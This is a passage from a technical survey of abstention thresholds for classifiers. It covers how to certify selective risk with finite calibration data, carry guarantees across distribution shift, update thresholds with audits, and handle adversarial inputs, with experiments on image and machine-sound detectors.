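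However, the proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance. The search chooses its second threshold after counting errors at the first, on the same images, so there are two possible second thresholds, four possible third ones, and so on. A strict Bonferroni correction would count every threshold that the search could reach, up to 5,000 here instead of 13. With $\delta = 0.001$, this raises the minimum number of error-free images by about 60%. The good test results suggest that the gap had little effect in these experiments, but they don't prove the guarantee. The correction by $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ is still in use, for instance in *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies the algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

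### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the selective risk exceeds $\alpha$. The p-value is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors among $k$ answers if the true error rate were exactly $\alpha$. The p-value is at most $\delta'$ exactly when the Clopper-Pearson limit is at most $\alpha$, so with a Bonferroni correction the tests give the same certificate as before.

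The gain comes from testing in a fixed order. Before looking at the calibration labels, the engineer lists the thresholds, usually from strictest to most permissive. The engineer then tests them in that order, each at the full level $\delta$, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

No correction is necessary. If any thresholds on the list have true risk above $\alpha$, the position of the first one depends on the population and the list, not on the calibration data. The procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if it certifies this first one, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The argument holds even if selective risk sometimes rises with the threshold. An inversion zone may make the procedure stop early, but it can't make the certificate invalid.

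On requests to a voice assistant, Basu found that testing in a fixed order raised the guaranteed coverage from 73.8% to 94.0%, using a 10% target and Hoeffding's bound. But this target limits the share of all inputs that the system answers wrongly, $\phi R$ in the earlier notation. That share is never larger than the selective risk, so the target is easier to meet than a 10% limit on selective risk.

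For selective risk, starting with the strictest threshold can end the procedure immediately. With $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, a threshold that accepts ten calibration images fails even if all ten answers are correct, because a threshold with no errors needs at least 22 accepted images to pass. The procedure then stops without testing the thresholds that might have passed.

Balaji therefore takes the list of thresholds from training data and starts at a threshold expected to accept one to four times the minimum number of examples. A simulation sets the multiple before anyone sees the calibration labels. Starting at exactly the minimum is usually a poor choice because a single error then ends the procedure.

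Balaji tested this on language models' solutions to maths problems, with 67 to 158 problems for calibration. When the target was three quarters of each model's overall error rate, average coverage was 16%, compared with 5% under the Bonferroni correction. Even with this gain, the systems abstained on most problems.

### ShiftGuard

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, tests these rules on ordinary images with no distribution shift. Gogulapati trained one neural network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and set aside separate images for choosing the network, building the scores and calibrating the thresholds. The network classified 92.9% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

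The study compared five confidence scores:

- the maximum softmax probability
- entropy, which measures how widely the softmax values are spread over the classes (with its sign reversed, so that higher means more confident)
- the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and the average for the predicted class (also reversed)
- a combination of the first two
- a combination of all three

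Each of the five scores had 21 candidate thresholds, and Gogulapati tested each threshold with 250, 500 and 1,000 calibration images. That makes $5 \times 21 \times 3 = 315$ rules, so dividing $\delta = 0.05$ equally among them gave each an allowance of about 0.00016. The table shows the share of test images that the system answered when the target was 5%.

| Confidence score | 250 calibration images | 500 | 1,000 |
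|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | not certified | not certified | 62.0% |
| Softmax and entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | not certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |

At the chosen entropy threshold, the system answered 846 of the 1,000 calibration images and got 15 wrong, which gave an upper limit of 4.03% on its error rate. It answered 84.8% of the test images and got 2.05% of those answers wrong.

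With 250 images, no threshold could be certified for the distance score or for the combination of all three scores, so the system answered nothing under those rules. Certifying a threshold for a 5% target required at least 171 accepted images with no errors, or 220 with one error. Maximum softmax probability and entropy each had a threshold that accepted 178 images without an error, which was just enough. The distance score ranked images less well. Among the 5,000 test images it ranked highest, 48 were errors, compared with 8 for entropy.

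The small calibration set also hurt the scores that passed. With 250 images, the system using entropy made errors on only 0.65% of its answers, far below the 5% allowed, and abstained on images it could probably have answered within the target. Much of the threshold's strictness comes from correcting for 315 rules at once. An engineer who had already chosen entropy and one calibration size would need to correct for only 21.

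Gogulapati also tried a 10% target, but this was a weak test because the network's error rate without abstention was only 7.1%. The whole comparison comes from one training run, so it illustrates how certificates work but does not establish which score is best.

### What a certificate guarantees

Write $\hat{\tau}$ for the threshold that the procedure chooses. The certificate guarantees that

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration data}}\left[\, R(\hat{\tau}) > \alpha \,\right] \leq \delta$$

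Selective risk is a rate over the whole population, so the certificate does not guarantee anything about a single image or a particular batch. If the true risk is exactly 5%, about one in eight batches of 100 answers will still contain eight or more errors.

The probability $\delta$ refers to the draw of calibration data. If many engineers followed the same procedure, each with their own calibration set, we would expect at most a fraction $\delta$ of them to get a threshold that is too risky. Engineers who find no threshold they can certify count as successes, because a system that never answers makes no errors.

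That convention matters when certificates are rare. Balaji shows that if the procedure issues a certificate with probability $P$, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as $\delta/P$. If $\delta = 0.1$ and the procedure issues a certificate for one calibration set in five, up to half of the certificates could be wrong.

In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 calibration examples, the procedure issued a certificate in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. In most of the simulated settings, a typical wrong certificate for a 10% target would mean a true risk only slightly above the target, about 10.4% to 11.2%. Certificates were rarely wrong when the procedure issued them often. In a setting where 56% of draws produced a certificate, only 0.3% of the certificates were wrong.

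An ordinary certificate also does not guarantee a minimum coverage. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) adds a lower bound on coverage, computed from the number of accepted calibration examples. The procedure returns a threshold only if it meets both the risk target and a required minimum coverage, and otherwise reports that none qualifies.

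The certificate assumes that the calibration images and later images are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together wouldn't change their joint probability. The binomial calculation makes the stronger assumption that the images are independent draws from the same population. A thousand frames from ten videos aren't independent, because neighbouring frames show the same vehicle and the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together.

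In the earlier haze example, a certificate for a 5% target could have been correct for the first location, but it would not have applied to the second, where selective risk was 7.2%. A guarantee for the second location needs other assumptions about how the population changes.

### Set coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses calibration data and a target $\alpha$, but it returns a set of labels, such as "truck or bus". It guarantees a minimum set coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the correct label.

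To build the sets, the engineer scores how badly each calibration image fits its correct label, for example by taking one minus the softmax value of that label. With $n$ calibration images, the cutoff is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. For a new image, the system includes every label that scores no higher than the cutoff. Since the images are exchangeable, the score of the new image's correct label is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking, so the set contains that label with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

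The guarantee is an average over all images, so a system that answers only when the set contains exactly one label can be wrong on more than a share $\alpha$ of its answers. Suppose the sets for 1,000 images have 90% set coverage and 400 of the sets contain a single label. All 100 misses could be among those 400, which would make the selective risk 25%. In Basu's tests at a 10% target, the sets contained 1.67 labels on average, so a system that has to take one action would often still need a rule for choosing among them.

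The set-coverage guarantee also averages over the draw of calibration data, so one calibration set may give less than 90% set coverage as long as the average is at least 90%. A certified threshold instead limits how often a calibration set can lead to a selective risk above the target.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the average guarantee from missing the correct label to other losses. For a loss of at most 1, the method adds one imaginary calibration example with the worst possible loss, then picks the least cautious setting whose average loss is within $\alpha$. This works if making the setting more cautious never increases the loss on any example. Basu's risk, the share of all inputs answered wrongly, meets this condition because raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions.

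Selective risk does not meet the requirement that the loss never increase as the threshold rises. The target can be written as an average over all images by assigning a loss of $1-\alpha$ to each wrong answer, $-\alpha$ to each correct answer, and zero to each abstention. Selective risk is then at most $\alpha$ exactly when the average loss is at most zero. As *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) explains, raising the threshold past a wrong answer lowers this loss, but raising it past a correct answer increases it from $-\alpha$ to zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that their original method can fail badly when the loss can either rise or fall as the threshold increases.

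Two later papers provide guarantees that hold on average for non-monotone losses. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses a finite list of thresholds and allows an excess risk that shrinks as the calibration set grows but increases slowly with the length of the list. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, bases the correction on how much the result changes when one example is removed from the calibration data.

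On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% error target, Angelopoulos estimated a correction of only 0.6 percentage points by resampling the calibration data. Accuracy on the answered images was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn-then-Test was much more cautious. There is still no proof that the resampling estimate is reliable.

The average guarantee gives more coverage, but many calibration sets can still produce a threshold that is slightly too risky. An engineer who calibrates a system once has only one calibration set, so the stricter guarantee is usually closer to what the operator wants.

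## What can be guaranteed when conditions change

Some methods for carrying a guarantee over to a new population require exact figures for how common each kind of image has become. Others need only a batch of unlabelled images or a stream of labels, but they tend to give weaker guarantees or abstain more.

### Reweighting the calibration images

Suppose the engineer knows the density ratio $w(x)$ for every image. In the haze example, hazy images are now 6 times as common as in the calibration data, and clear ones are $40/90 \approx 0.44$ times as common. Under covariate shift, the engineer can imitate the new population by counting each calibration image $w(x)$ times. Let $A$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, and let $L$ be 1 if its label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

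$$R' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,A\,L\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,w\,A\,]}$$

where both averages run over the calibration population. The 22.2 wrong answers now count as 43.2 and the 850 answers count as 600, so $R'$ is 7.2%. That is the true selective risk in the new place, and the engineer has found it without labelling a single image from there.

To certify a threshold, Liu and colleagues rearrange $R' \leq \alpha$ into a condition on one average:

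$$\mathbb{E}[\,w\,A\,(L-\alpha)\,] \leq 0$$

Each wrong answer contributes $w(1-\alpha)$, each right answer contributes $-w\alpha$, and each abstention contributes nothing. The engineer computes the mean $\bar{Z}$ and variance $V$ of these contributions over $n$ calibration images, and certifies the threshold if the following upper limit is at most zero:

$$\bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,r\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

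Here $r$ is the gap between the largest and smallest possible contributions. A few heavily weighted images increase both $V$ and $r$. With a 10% target, a wrong answer on a hazy image contributes 5.4, and one on a clear image contributes 0.4. One extra error on a hazy image would raise the estimated risk by a percentage point.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and errors at exactly their expected rates, certifying the 0.70 threshold would take about 190 calibration images for the original population and about 8,300 for the hazy one. Part of the increase comes from the hazy population's higher true risk, since 7.2% is much closer to the target than 2.6% is. Even with labelled images taken directly from the new place, certification would take about 1,600. The remaining factor of five comes from weighting old images to represent new ones.

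Only the weights on answered images matter for this test. The 850 answered images carry about as much information as 225 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. In one family of simulations, Liu and colleagues found that the number of labels their method needed correlated strongly with this kind of measure when it was computed over answered images (rank correlation 0.94), but hardly at all when it was computed over all images (0.03).

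In practice the engineer has to estimate the weights, and an error in them biases the estimated risk. If the engineer thought that hazy images made up 50% of the new population when the true share was 60%, the estimated selective risk would be 6.0%, and more labels from the old population would not correct the error. A valid certificate must include an extra margin for it.

### Promising a minimum coverage as well

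An operator who has planned for a certain number of human reviewers needs a minimum coverage $\beta$ as well as a limit $\alpha$ on selective risk. Liu and colleagues study when an engineer can certify both selective risk $R' \leq \alpha$ and coverage $\phi' \geq \beta$ under covariate shift. Their procedure either returns a threshold that passes both tests or certifies none.

The two tests use different data. Estimating errors takes labels, which exist only for the $n$ images from the old population (the source). Estimating coverage takes only scores, so the engineer can use $m$ unlabelled images from the new population (the target). Let $s$ be the gap between $\beta$ and the largest coverage at which any rule could meet the risk target. Let $\kappa$ be a lower limit on how far the error rate exceeds $\alpha$ just below that largest coverage, when the rule accepts the safest inputs first.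 Ignoring constants and logarithms, the engineer needs

$$n \gtrsim \frac{\beta}{(\kappa s)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad m \gtrsim \frac{\beta}{s^2}$$

Halving the gap therefore quadruples both requirements, and extra unlabelled images can't make up for missing labels. These rates apply when the weights are known. In simulations designed to match the theory, the required number of labels scaled as the gap to the power −2.002, close to the predicted −2.

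When the weights are unknown, Liu and colleagues assume that the engineer can divide the inputs into $K$ groups in advance, and that the density ratio is the same for every input within a group. The engineer then estimates only $K$ numbers, by comparing how common each group is in the two samples.

Without some restriction of this kind, some cases can't be settled with any amount of data. Liu and colleagues prove this for $\alpha = \beta = 50\%$, when the engineer knows only that no input has become more than $B$ times as common, for any $B$ of at least 2. The core of the proof uses many pairs of tiny groups. Suppose that in each pair the system gets 70% of one group wrong and 30% of the other. In the new population, one group in each pair becomes 1.5 times as common and the other becomes half as common. The risk over the pairs is 60% if the error-prone groups grew and 40% if they shrank.

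Labelled source images reveal which groups are error-prone, and unlabelled target images reveal which groups grew. To connect the two facts, the engineer needs images of both kinds from the same pair. For any $n$ and $m$, there is a version of the problem with so many pairs that this almost never happens. Any procedure that issues false certificates at most one time in eight must then refuse at least half the time in some populations where a good threshold exists, even though the largest achievable coverage there is 75%. (The worst-case limit based on $B$ remains valid, but it helps only when the calibration error rate is far below the target.)

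Liu and colleagues also simulated 1,024 settings, repeating each at least 1,000 times. In these simulations, they counted a certificate as false if the system missed either the risk target or the minimum coverage.

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with significantly too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Weights estimated by group | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
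| No test of minimum coverage | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates taken at face value | 1,024 | 662 |
| Worst-case robust method | 0 | 0 |

The two methods designed for the joint guarantee issued no false certificates. The methods that issued many were not designed to guarantee both limits, so their failures mainly show that guaranteeing one limit does not automatically guarantee the other.

The drop from 583 settings to 8 matters more to an engineer, who will rarely know the weights. In one setting, the method with known weights needed 16,384 examples to certify a threshold every time, while the implementable method needed 1,048,576. The two methods also differ in other details, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole factor of 64. The number of groups also makes a large difference. Given about a million examples, the implementable method always succeeded with 4 groups, 72% of the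 time with 8, and never with 16 or more.

Liu and colleagues then tried the implementable method on real questions. They calibrated it on SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia articles) and applied it to NewsQA (questions about news stories), requiring selective risk of at most 10% and coverage of at least 60%. They tested two language models, with 1,000 resamples of the data for each, and the procedure refused every time.

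Labels from NewsQA later supported the refusals. At 10% risk, the estimated largest coverage was 5% for Llama-3-8B and 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Llama, treating the estimates as exact led to a claim of success in 99.9% of resamples, when the true risk was about 28%. However, the method refuses in nearly every simulated setting, so it would probably have refused here even if the demand had been achievable.

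### A threshold for each known group

An engineer can avoid estimating the new proportions by making every group safe on its own. Suppose group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the new population. The system answers a share $c_g$ of its inputs and gets a share $r_g$ of those answers wrong. If $r_g \leq \alpha$ in every group that receives answers, then

$$R' = \frac{\sum_g q_g\,c_g\,r_g}{\sum_g q_g\,c_g} \;\leq\; \frac{\sum_g q_g\,c_g\,\alpha}{\sum_g q_g\,c_g} = \alpha$$

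If $c_g$ and $r_g$ stay the same within each group, every mixture of these groups meets the target, whatever the shares $q_g$.

With a 5% error target, the recogniser can keep its 0.70 threshold for clear images, where 2% of its answers are wrong. Hazy images need a higher threshold, because 15% of its answers on them are wrong at 0.70. No hazy image in the earlier example scores 0.90 or more, so a threshold of 0.90 for hazy images would make the recogniser abstain on all of them. Selective risk would then be 2% in both places. Compared with using the single threshold, coverage would fall from 85% to 81% in the old place and from 60% to 36% in the new one.

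The engineer also has to certify each group separately. To keep the total failure probability at 0.1 across 20 groups, each with one threshold fixed in advance, the engineer can allow 0.005 per group. With a target error rate of 5%, each group then needs at least 104 accepted images without an error, or 2,080 in all. A rare group may not have that many images. The system must also recognise each image's group during use, since a hazy image mistaken for a clear one gets the wrong threshold.

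The proof doesn't cover an unseen group, because nothing limits its error rate. Liu and colleagues calculate how much unfamiliar input makes a joint guarantee impossible. If an operator requires at least 60% coverage and at most 10% selective risk, at least 54% of all inputs must receive a correct answer. The engineer can't count on any correct answers among unfamiliar inputs, so the whole 54% must come from familiar ones. Once unfamiliar inputs exceed 46% of the total, no procedure can reliably certify that both requirements are met. The sensor fault affected 60% of images, which is above that limit.

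### Correcting for a change in class proportions

Under label shift, the true classes behave like groups, so if each class meets the target by itself, every mixture of the classes does too. But the engineer can't set separate thresholds for trucks and tanks, because the true class is unknown when the system must answer or abstain.

Instead, the engineer can estimate the new proportions from the labels that the classifier predicts. Suppose the recogniser, made to name every image, calls 80% of tanks "tank" and also calls 5% of trucks "tank". On the new road it labels 42.5% of images "tank". If $p$ is the true share of tanks, then

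$$0.80\,p + 0.05\,(1-p) = 0.425$$

so $p$ is 50%. With more classes, this becomes a system of linear equations, and its coefficients come from a table of true against predicted labels in the calibration data. Lipton and colleagues developed this method for classifiers whose scores are not accurate probabilities.

The estimate is less reliable when the classifier separates the classes poorly. Here an error of one percentage point in the 42.5% changes $p$ by about 1.3 points. If the classifier called only 15% of tanks "tank", the same error would change $p$ by 10 points.

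Tanks made up 10% of vehicles on the old road, so the weights are 5 for tanks and 0.56 for trucks. The engineer can put these weights into the reweighted risk test, again with a margin for estimation error. Another use, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) mentions, is to correct the classifier's probabilities with Bayes' rule:

$$p'(y \mid x) \propto w_y\, p(y \mid x)$$

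In the earlier example, the correction lowers the blurry outline's score from 0.90 to 0.50, which is below the threshold of 0.70, so the system now abstains.

The correction doesn't guarantee the target by itself. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) notes that the estimated probabilities may be inaccurate even before any shift, and adjusting for the new class proportions doesn't fix that. So the engineer still has to certify a threshold for the corrected scores. Class proportions can also change differently across groups, so *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) estimates them within each group before choosing thresholds.

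If some labels arrive later, the engineer can use them to test the correction. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) describes a test that accumulates evidence on whether a correction chosen in advance improves the predictions. The engineer can check the result at any time without invalidating the test. A result that stays below the test's threshold is inconclusive, since there may be too few labels.

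### Updating the threshold during use

Labels from the new conditions make most of these assumptions unnecessary. If a labelled batch arrives after each change, which *SHIFT-JEV* allows for, the engineer can use that batch to issue an ordinary certificate, which is valid until conditions change again.

In many systems, people review and label only the deferred inputs. Those labels give no direct information about selective risk, so the operator also has to check some of the answered inputs.

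Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, build an updating rule around random checks. People review every input that scores below the current threshold $\tau_t$ and a random share $\gamma$ of the others. The threshold then moves only when a reviewer finds an error:

$$\tau_{t+1} = \tau_t + \begin{cases} -\eta\,\alpha & \text{if the error was on a deferred input} \\ \eta\,(1-\gamma-\alpha)/\gamma & \text{if a random check found it on an accepted one} \end{cases}$$

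The constant $\eta$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an error in the queue lowers the threshold by 0.001, and an error found by a random check raises it by 0.17. The upward step is larger because each error found by a check represents about 20 errors among the accepted inputs. The threshold can't rise or fall forever, so the steps must nearly cancel in the long run. They cancel when a share $\alpha$ of all the system's errors goes unreviewed.

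If $n_T$ is the expected number of errors over the whole period, this share differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n_T}$$

The result holds however the inputs change, as long as reviewers always recognise an error. But with these settings, the system would have to make 12,000 errors before the limit came within one percentage point of the target.

The guarantee also concerns the share of errors that escape review, not selective risk, which is the error rate among answered inputs. Suppose a system makes 200 errors on 1,000 inputs and 20 of them, or 10%, escape review. Those 20 errors are 3.3% of the unreviewed answers if there are 600 such answers, but 20% if there are only 100. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a method for limiting selective risk itself, which requests labels at random from a recent window of inputs and uses them to compute an upper limit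 on that risk.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for judging content quality with the same gap in its labels. People usually label the items it escalates, but items it passes automatically get labels only through audits. To estimate the miss rate, the developers weight each audited item by one over its probability of audit. An item with a 5% chance of audit counts 20 times, so rarely audited items add the same kind of noise to the estimate as large density ratios do.

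A system can also make random checks by abstaining on extra inputs. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) studies a system that sees the correct label only when it abstains. The system keeps a list of $N$ candidate rules and removes any rule that a label proves wrong. When the remaining rules disagree, it abstains with probability $p$ and otherwise gives one of their answers. Over $T$ inputs, it abstains about $pT$ more times than the rule that abstains least among those in the list that make no mistakes. The number of mistakes is at most of order $N \log N / p$.

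Reducing $p$ therefore means fewer abstentions but more mistakes, and Gangrade and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off as $T$ grows. However, the constants are large. With 100 rules, a million inputs, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem allows about 10,000 extra abstentions and 750,000 mistakes, so it is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for predicting performance.

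A chatbot may get feedback only on the answers it gives, because users can't rate an answer it withheld. For this case, *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) proposes drawing the threshold at random for each question and shifting probability towards thresholds that have done well. A rating of an answer given at one threshold also applies to every lower threshold, since the system would have given the same answer. Over $T$ questions, the number of wrong answers beyond the allowed share $\alpha$ grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, even if an adversary picks the questions. Any excess of the selective risk over $\alpha$ therefore shrinks towards zero if the system answers most questions, but the bound gives no useful limit on that excess if the system answers only about $\sqrt{T}$ of them.

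All these long-run guarantees average over time, so a system can exceed its target error rate throughout a week of fog and still meet it over the year.

### Arbitrary and adversarial inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) allow the new inputs to be anything, including inputs that an attacker chose after studying the classifier. They assume two classes and one fixed rule, from a known family, that labels every old and new input correctly. An ordinary confidence threshold gives no protection in this setting. An attacker who finds one input that the system accepts and misclassifies can send it repeatedly, and the selective risk then approaches 100%.

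Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore looks at a whole batch of unlabelled new inputs before it decides which to answer:

1. Train a classifier $h$ that makes no errors on the labelled training data.
2. Search the family for another rule that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the new batch, counting only inputs the system would still answer.
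3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat the search until no such rule remains.

The correct rule is in the family and agrees with $h$ on all the training data. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the correct rule would be a candidate in step 2, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm needs at most $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

The guarantee depends on the family's VC dimension $d$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With $n$ training examples and $n$ new inputs, set

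$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system then wrongly answers at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of new inputs and abstains on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs from the old population. For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100,000 examples of each kind, these limits are about 20% and 10%. With 10 million of each, they fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate is unavoidable. Without a shift, the error falls much faster, roughly as $d/n$.

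The algorithm may also abstain on every input from the new population if those inputs are unfamiliar enough. The 2.3% is a share of all inputs, so if the system answers only a tenth of them, up to 23% of its answers could be wrong. A family flexible enough to fit any labelling of its training data has $d \geq n$, which pushes the limit above 100%. Large neural networks can often do this, so the theorem guarantees little for the classifiers people actually use. With label noise, if the best rule still gets a share $\nu$ of inputs wrong, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and abstentions stay below the order of $\sqrt{\nu}$.

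Kalai and Kanade obtained the faster rate in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* by giving each abstention a fixed cost $c$ and each error a cost of 1. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses abstentions to minimise the worst total cost that any of those rules would imply. With $D$ for the total variation distance between the populations, the expected cost per input is at most

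$$c\,D + \frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}$$

For the two mixes of clear and hazy images, $D$ is 0.5. If $c = 0.1$, $d = 10$ and $n = 100{,}000$, the limit is 5.4%, nearly all of it from abstention. A second form of the theorem uses the fact that no image becomes more than 6 times as common. This removes the abstention term and multiplies the other term by 6, which gives a limit of 2.2%. Both limits apply to the same algorithm, which doesn't require either population to be known. The guarantee limits the average loss, but doesn't limit errors and abstentions separately.

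Both algorithms need a batch of new inputs. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) consider inputs that arrive one at a time, in an ordinary stream to which an attacker can add any number of inputs. Every mistake counts, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary. When the distribution of ordinary inputs is known and $d = 10$, the system makes at most 480 mistakes on a million inputs and, on average, at most two unnecessary abstentions.

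If that distribution is unknown to the system and the attacker fixes the added inputs in advance, the best balanced guarantee is of order $\sqrt{dT}$ for both, or roughly 3,000. This holds even if the system never receives the correct label after abstaining.

### Assumptions that unlabelled data cannot confirm

Unlabelled inputs can sometimes disprove one of these assumptions but can't confirm it. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a version of this for thresholds set separately for each class. Two populations can contain the same images but differ in which ones belong to a class, and that class then needs a different threshold in each population. More unlabelled images give a more precise description of the inputs, but they don't show which population is the real one.

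| Method | What the operator can check | What the operator must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Known density ratios | The reweighted calibration data predict the coverage seen in the new place | Each input has the same chance of each label as before |
| Density ratios estimated by group | Every group has enough calibration images | The density ratio is constant within each group |
| A threshold for each group | Every group met the target in calibration | New images in a group resemble the old ones, and no unseen group gets answers |
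| Label-shift correction | Calibration scores, reweighted to the estimated class proportions, match the new scores | Each class looks as it did before |
| Updates with random checks | The checks are random and happen at the planned rate | Reviewers recognise every error |
| Abstention on arbitrary inputs | The abstention rate on held-out inputs from the old population is low | One rule from the assumed family labels old and new inputs correctly |

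## Experiments with images and sound

Researchers can test an abstention threshold on a new population either by keeping the old threshold and measuring the new coverage and selective risk, or by drawing a new risk-coverage curve from the new data. In most image experiments, they draw the curve, although a deployed system has only its threshold. Zhou and Wang kept the old threshold when they audited detectors for faulty machines and fake pictures.

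### The same data, split two ways

The audit's sound detectors score recordings of seven machine types, including fans, gearboxes and valves, for signs of a fault. Each type has 200 clips, half of them abnormal. The image detector scores 1,500 pictures for signs that a generator made them. Of these, 800 are real and 100 come from each of seven image generators.

In both tasks, the system either accepts an input as normal or abstains, so its errors are the abnormal sounds and fake pictures that it accepts. If it accepted everything, it would be wrong on 50% of the sounds and 47% of the pictures.

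Zhou and Wang changed only how they divided the data between calibration and testing. A random split puts every machine type or generator in both parts, which makes the calibration and test inputs exchangeable. A grouped split calibrates on some types or generators and tests on the others, as might happen when a factory installs a new kind of machine after engineers have set the threshold. If a certified threshold holds under random splits but fails under grouped splits of the same data, the difference between groups must be the cause, since a faulty bound or a bug in the code would cause failures in both.

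The cleanest version of this comparison uses simulated data. Six groups differ in how common errors are (5% to 45% of inputs), how well the score separates errors from correct answers, and how high the scores are overall. In each of 100 grouped trials, Zhou and Wang calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The certificates allowed the error rate to exceed the target in at most 10% of trials. The table shows how often it did, and the last column gives the results for a more cautious rule.

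| Threshold rule | Target | Random splits | Grouped splits | Grouped splits, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |
| Betting bound | 10% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Betting bound | 20% | 1% | 29% | 3% |
| No certificate | 10% | 49% | 49% | 22% |

Across all targets, the two certified rules had violations in at most 1% of random splits and in 9% to 30% of grouped splits. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger figures. The 95% confidence interval for the 27% figure is 19% to 37%, well above the permitted 10%.

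Thresholds without a certificate failed about half the time under both kinds of split. As in the simulated trials, chance alone often pushes their error rates over the target. Swapping the groups makes the test population easier about as often as harder.

With a 10% target, average coverage under the Clopper-Pearson rule was 64% for random splits and 62% for grouped ones. Rises and falls in coverage in individual trials largely cancel out in these averages, because every choice of three calibration groups has a mirror image in which the calibration and test groups swap.

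Results were more mixed for the real detectors. Under random splits, certified thresholds had violations at most 2% of the time. Uncertified thresholds had them 20% to 68% of the time on sounds and 34% to 52% on pictures. Some of the uncertified failures may reflect small test sets. With a 20% target, one sound detector accepted only about 23 of 700 test clips on average, so a single extra error could change the result.

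Under grouped splits, the Clopper-Pearson rule violated a 10% target on pictures in 2% of trials and a 20% target in 6%, both within the permitted 10% of trials. On sounds, with a 40% target, the violation rate for three of the four detectors rose from 0–2% to 18–26%. The 9% to 30% range therefore describes the simulated groups, which differed in several ways at once, and real groups may cause fewer violations.

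The results for pictures also look better than they are, because a system that accepts nothing counts as a success. With a 20% target, the rule accepted only 10% of pictures on average, even under random splits. The sound detectors were weaker, and at least one accepted fewer than 1% of clips with a 40% target. These detectors are good enough to show that a certificate can fail on real data, but they were too weak for use in a factory.

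### How the hardest groups cause violations

Zhou and Wang traced the violations to a few groups. The image detector ranked a fake from the generator GLIDE as more suspicious than a real picture 98% of the time, but only 69% of the time for a fake from VQDM. A threshold calibrated on all the generators together, with a 20% target, let through 0% to 2% of fakes among accepted images for the easiest generators and 23% to 30% for VQDM and Midjourney.

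In 100 grouped trials that each held out three generators, violations depended almost entirely on which three were held out. There were no violations when the test set contained at most one of the three generators that Zhou and Wang class as hardest. The violation rate was 21% with two of them and 100% with all three. The 100% figure probably comes from about three trials, because only one of the 35 possible choices holds out all three.

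Valves were the one especially hard group for the sound detectors. One detector ranked abnormal valve sounds above normal ones only 54.5% of the time, barely better than chance. With a 40% target, violations occurred in 63% of the trials that held out valves and in none of the others.

An average violation rate of 6% can be misleading because an operator faces only one particular set of new groups. The threshold will almost certainly hold if the new generators resemble GLIDE, but it may fail nearly every time if they resemble VQDM, and the operator can't tell from the calibration data which case applies.

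Tests on held-out groups have the same limitation. A failure proves that the certificate does not extend to new groups of that kind, but a success covers only groups already collected. A future generator may be harder to detect than any of the seven.

### The cost of the strictest group threshold

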